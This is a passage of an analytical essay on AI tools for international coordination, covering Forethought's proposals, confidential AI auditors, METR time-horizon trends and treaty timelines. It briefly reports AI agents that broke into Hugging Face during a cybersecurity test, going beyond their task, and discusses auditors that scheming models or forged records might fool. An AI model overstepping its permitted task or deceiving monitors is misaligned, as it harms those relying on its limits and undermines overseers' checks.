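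A related idea is that B could protect its warehouse by giving its AI delegate a "surrogate goal" of protecting a worthless token, for which the delegate would pay the same ransom as for the warehouse. If the token was easier to threaten, A would threaten that instead, and carrying out the threat would destroy nothing of value. But this arguably works only if B adopts the goal before anyone makes other commitments.

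Parties that commit early also risk fixing terms permanently before they understand them. In 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic to divide the lands that Europeans were discovering, without knowing what most of those lands were or consulting the people who lived there. Other European powers ignored the line, and it eventually lost its force. A treaty-enforcing AI could have kept it in place. An agreement today to divide the resources of space, or to share computing power according to who owns the most chips, might later look just as arbitrary.

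### Forethought's reply

Forethought accepts that coordination tools could empower bad actors at least as much as good ones. But it expects that speeding up work on some of these tools would do more good than harm, because the benefits could be very large and people could use the tools to organise against cartels and coups. It also thinks that some kinds of coordination tool will be necessary to get through the transition to advanced AI safely. These are judgements, as nobody has measured the benefits against the harms, and Forethought calls the balance an open question.

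Forethought's main recommendation is to choose "defense-favoured" designs. This resembles the philosophy that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes in *d/acc* (2025), which favours technologies that defend people and spread power. The pricing experiments support the general idea that design matters, since changing what agents could see changed whether they kept prices high. But they do not show which coordination tools would favour defence. Forethought says it is not yet confident about which ones would, and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

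Forethought also wants wide access, partly because expensive tools would otherwise favour the wealthy. The unequal prices in Project Deal support this concern. But wide access might make price collusion easier if every seller uses similar agents. Keppo and colleagues found that language models did not sustain collusion with a simpler kind of pricing program, and they suggest that policymakers encourage a variety of algorithms. Wide access to a variety of good tools may therefore be best.

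Forethought thinks transparent uses, such as openly facilitating a public meeting, carry little risk of misuse. This is plausible, because conspirators avoid public records. But rivals who want to verify an AI agreement without exposing their secrets need confidential tools. Background networking poses a similar problem, since making people's wishes easy to see lets governments and companies use them for surveillance, while keeping them completely private lets criminals find partners unnoticed. Forethought suggests filters that control who can see what, but is unsure how best to solve the problem.

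Finally, Forethought expects companies to build coordination tools anyway, and to build them less carefully if nobody thoughtful gets involved early. Some evidence from commerce supports this. Nearly half the participants in Project Deal said they would pay for such a service, and Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some fares. The argument is weaker for confidential monitoring, which Forethought thinks may depend on public or charitable funding. Funders who paid for a confidential auditor to verify treaties could also be giving cartels an auditor they would not otherwise have had. Funders could restrict the service to agreements that a public authority had approved, but the restriction would work only while nobody else could copy the system.

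## Whether narrow AI is enough, and soon enough

Coordination tools can only justify these risks if they are ready in time. Even if the tools are narrow AI, they may not be easier to build or safer than the advanced systems that an agreement would restrain, because "narrow" can mean either that a system has a limited task or that it has limited ability. A pocket calculator is narrow in both senses. A system that only designed missile interceptors, but did so better than any living engineer, would have a limited task and enormous ability.

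Nearly all the proposals limit the task, but they differ greatly in the ability they need:

| Proposal | Ability it needs |
|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Roughly that of present models |
| Advice for human negotiators | Roughly that of present models |
| Agents for small everyday bargains | Present models for trials, with better security for anything valuable |
| Mediator between rival states or AI companies | Reliability and security that no system has yet |
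| Confidential AI auditor | The same, plus good judgement about doubtful evidence |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | Enough power to deter a state, and aims that both sides can verify |
| Drexler's defensive build-up | Far beyond present models |

An AI mediator or auditor does not need to be exceptionally capable, and a more capable model would not automatically be more secure or provably neutral.

Drexler's plan needs much more capable AI. He uses "advanced AI" to mean a comprehensive range of highly effective services, or "steerable superintelligence" used as a resource. He expects language models to pass people's requests to many specialised systems, each doing a bounded job. Together, though, those systems could design weapons as well as defences. A system given a limited task may also go beyond it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were only supposed to be taking a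 cybersecurity test.

### When a tool needs the ability that the agreement would limit

Suppose two countries want to agree never to build AI above a certain level of ability. If an AI tool below that level is good enough, they can use it to negotiate the agreement and to check compliance afterwards. But if the tool needs AI above that level, someone must first build what the countries wanted to prevent, and the tool itself may be dangerous.

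This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. A mediator has an easier job because it only has to help parties who are willing to agree. The argument applies more strongly to a treaty-enforcing AI, which has to be strong enough to deter a state.

Drexler avoids a contradiction because he wants to direct very capable AI towards defence rather than cap its ability. But his plan requires someone to build such AI and keep control of it before the defences exist. It offers little to governments that want an agreement because they doubt that anyone can control superintelligence.

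The parties could avoid this difficulty by starting with agreements that weaker tools can support. Alder and Birch could check a four-month halt to large training runs with power meters, cameras and a fairly simple auditor, and use that time to develop better tools for a longer agreement. The halt would also slow the improvement of any AI that a cheater might use against the auditor. Without a halt, an auditor soon becomes unsafe to rely on. One that is two years out of date might not recognise records forged by a new model, although a facilitation system that old can still summarise a meeting. The drawback is that the parties must make their first agreement when the tools are at their weakest.

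Several systems could also check one another, as Drexler suggests. Suppose a new auditor misses 10% of violations, and an older model, which experts think is too weak to scheme effectively, misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of violations will get past both. But using both also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest companies, and inspectors follow up every flag, they will investigate almost 10% of honest companies.

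Cross-checking protects well against a hidden fault in one model, but it doesn't help when all the models lack the necessary ability. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If no model can tell whether Birch's failed experiments are genuine, agreement among five models is only weak evidence that their answer is right.

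Governments could also plan ahead, as Drexler recommends. He thinks countries with advanced AI could shift their armed forces towards defence in years instead of decades, and perhaps in months. He adds that preparing for a slow transition covers most of the work that a fast one would need. This is true of draft treaty text and contacts between experts, but less so of technical plans, whose writers have to guess what AI will be able to do when governments need the plans. Planning also cannot show that an untested defence works.

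### Speeding up chosen tools

Forethought wants people to speed up helpful uses of AI relative to harmful ones, which it calls differential AI development. A tool cannot work until AI models are good enough for it, but people can shorten how long they then take to start using it.

Forethought suggests five things to work on. The last column applies each of them to a confidential auditor.

| What to improve | Why it might help | For a confidential auditor |
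|---|---|---|
| Data | Good examples of a task are often scarce | Save inspectors' working notes as well as their reports |
| Evaluation | A score gives developers a target, and can allow automatic training | Build mock data centres, some of which cheat, and count how many the auditor catches |
| Scaffolding, the software around a model | It can improve results before the next model arrives | Add programs that do the arithmetic and track which records the auditor has read |
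| Computing power | As AI does more research, the owners of chips decide which tools improve | Persuade AI companies to reserve chips for this work |
| Adoption | A tool may be held back by a poor interface or a lack of trust | Let officials practise with it on invented cases |

Evaluation may be the most important of these. Newsroom America attributes much of AI's progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This method works well when a computer can check the answer, and badly when success is hard to define or slow to confirm. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a treaty is fair. AI may therefore become very good at AI research before it becomes a good mediator or auditor, though the reverse order would be safer.

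Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could reverse such an order. The mock data centres would turn part of an auditor's job into a task with known answers. In its 2026 sketches, Forethought proposes something similar for facilitation, using games with clear ways to succeed and fail. It also suggests giving an AI arbitrator the evidence in real disputes while a human arbitrator makes the actual decision. Developers could then compare the AI's decisions with the human's without putting anyone's case at risk.

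Slowing a technology down takes more consensus than building a tool, because other investors can replace those who withdraw, and many people want the technology and will resist a slowdown. But acting alone works mostly for building the tool. A deal in which an AI company gives up some of its chips needs at least that company's consent, and two rival governments must both agree before they can share an auditor. One determined group could get an auditor ready for use, but could not put it inside a Chinese data centre on its own.

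In March 2025, Forethought suggested that about 30% of people in the existential-risk field should focus on such applications, and that the share might eventually pass half. It argued that these people could steer a very large amount of AI labour, and that many could work in parallel. In politics, by contrast, people compete for influence over a small number of decisions.

The 30% would cover automated safety research, forecasting and pandemic monitoring as well as coordination tools. The figure is a rough judgement, and someone could accept Forethought's reasoning but prefer a much smaller share. Saving old notes for training data takes very few resources, and ordinary software companies can build interfaces. Moving many people out of political work could also do harm if lack of political will is the main obstacle.

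### Whether the extra work would be wasted or harmful

If these tools are valuable, companies may build them without help. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that this could greatly reduce the effect of extra work. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or may invest less in a tool once a charity is paying for it. Later AI systems might do the same work at almost no cost, and new kinds of model could make the earlier work useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

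Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is valuable if it comes at a critical time. It recommends focusing on tools that companies have little reason to build, and on work that AI will be slow to automate because it involves people. It also prefers good datasets to software designed around one model, because the datasets are more likely to remain useful.

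The reply is stronger for some coordination tools than for others. Companies would pay for help with mergers and supply contracts, so a charity might speed up the arrival of a commercial negotiation tool by only a few weeks or months. A system for inspecting a rival state's data centres has very few possible customers. Forethought thinks people could speed up poorly rewarded applications of this kind by many months, or even years.

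Faster work on applications might also speed up AI in general and bring its dangers sooner. Forethought thinks negotiation tools would have little effect on the pace of AI. They might attract more investment to AI, but they would also draw talented people away from developing more powerful models. Some other tools, especially those that automate research, could have a larger effect. For these, Forethought recommends comparing the benefit of having the tool sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later.

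A confidential auditor probably falls between these cases. To tell whether six training runs are stages of one run, it must understand AI training almost as well as Birch's engineers do. The examples used to train it for this could also help Birch automate its research. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the examples private, but rivals would then find it harder to check how the auditor was trained.

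### What six months is worth

METR measures progress by the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

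At this rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (1.67 doublings, or 2<sup>1.67</sup>). If a tool is ready six months earlier, AI's horizon at that point would be about a third as long, at 8.5 hours instead of 27. If the tool is ready a year earlier, the horizon would be about a tenth as long.

Developers may have only a few months to build a tool. Suppose an AI auditor needs a model with a 50-hour time horizon, and governments want to stop development at 200 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will go from 50 to 200 hours in 7.2 months. If developers need ten months after the first 50-hour model appears to build the auditor, test it and win both sides' trust, the auditor will be almost three months late. If earlier preparation cuts the ten months to four, the auditor will be ready about three months before the limit is reached.

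The trend seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Even with a 10% error, a tool that arrived six months earlier would meet AI with between 28% and 35% of the horizon it would have six months later. The horizons themselves are less certain. If METR had misjudged all the human times by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, a 27-hour horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours.

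An AI system with a third of another's time horizon does not necessarily have a third of its ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, equal multiples of task length came closer to equal steps in difficulty, so comparing horizons by ratio is less misleading for today's models.

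A larger doubt is whether the measure reflects ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's for the same models. Naam's figures for September 2026 imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is.

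The internal figures may be a better guide to when AI can serve as an auditor, because an audit involves messy records and has to be right far more than half the time. Naam also finds that real-world horizons grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If dangerous abilities are growing just as slowly, developers have more time to prepare. But if AI improves quickly at research that computers can check and slowly at messy work, the tools will fall further behind.

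### Treaties, forecasts and faster kinds of agreement

Arms-control treaties have usually taken years. The last column below shows how much a 27-hour horizon would grow between the start of talks and the treaty's entry into force if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Agreement | From opening of talks to signature | From signature to entry into force | AI time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
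| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 weeks | 2 months | 47 hours |
| New START, 2010 | 11 months | 10 months | About 8 months of full-time work |
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | 30 months | 4 months | About 10 years of full-time work |

The test ban is less encouraging than it looks, because the three weeks cover only the final round of talks that had begun in 1958. AI might shorten treaty negotiations, but it would do less to shorten ratification. The US Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, more than eight months after it was signed.

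If talks on an AI treaty began in December 2026 and went at the pace of New START, the treaty would enter into force in August 2028, which may be too late. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, an AI company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

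The forecasters relied most on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

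The AI Futures Project's record gives some reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Less than three months before the November forecast, the acceleration they now infer had a probability of less than 4% under their own model. Their methods produce arrival dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, all earlier than August 2028.

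Automating AI research might not lead straight to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation much sooner than before, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments might still hold it back. In that case, governments would have longer to use their tools, though they would already be dealing with very capable AI.

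If advanced AI arrives as soon as some forecasts suggest, governments will need a faster way to reach agreement than an ordinary treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. The two governments did this without negotiation or ratification, but also without agreed inspections. Two governments could announce matching limits on AI training just as quickly, and they would trust each other's limits more if monitoring equipment and a simple AI auditor were ready. An AI mediator that needed another two years of development would come too late to help.

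AI agents may soon write most of the software for these tools, which would reduce the value of writing it now. But officials in two countries need months to try out an auditor, attack it and decide whether to rely on it, and AI agents cannot shorten that process. Groups that want the tools ready in 2027 would therefore benefit from starting those trials with the models they already have.
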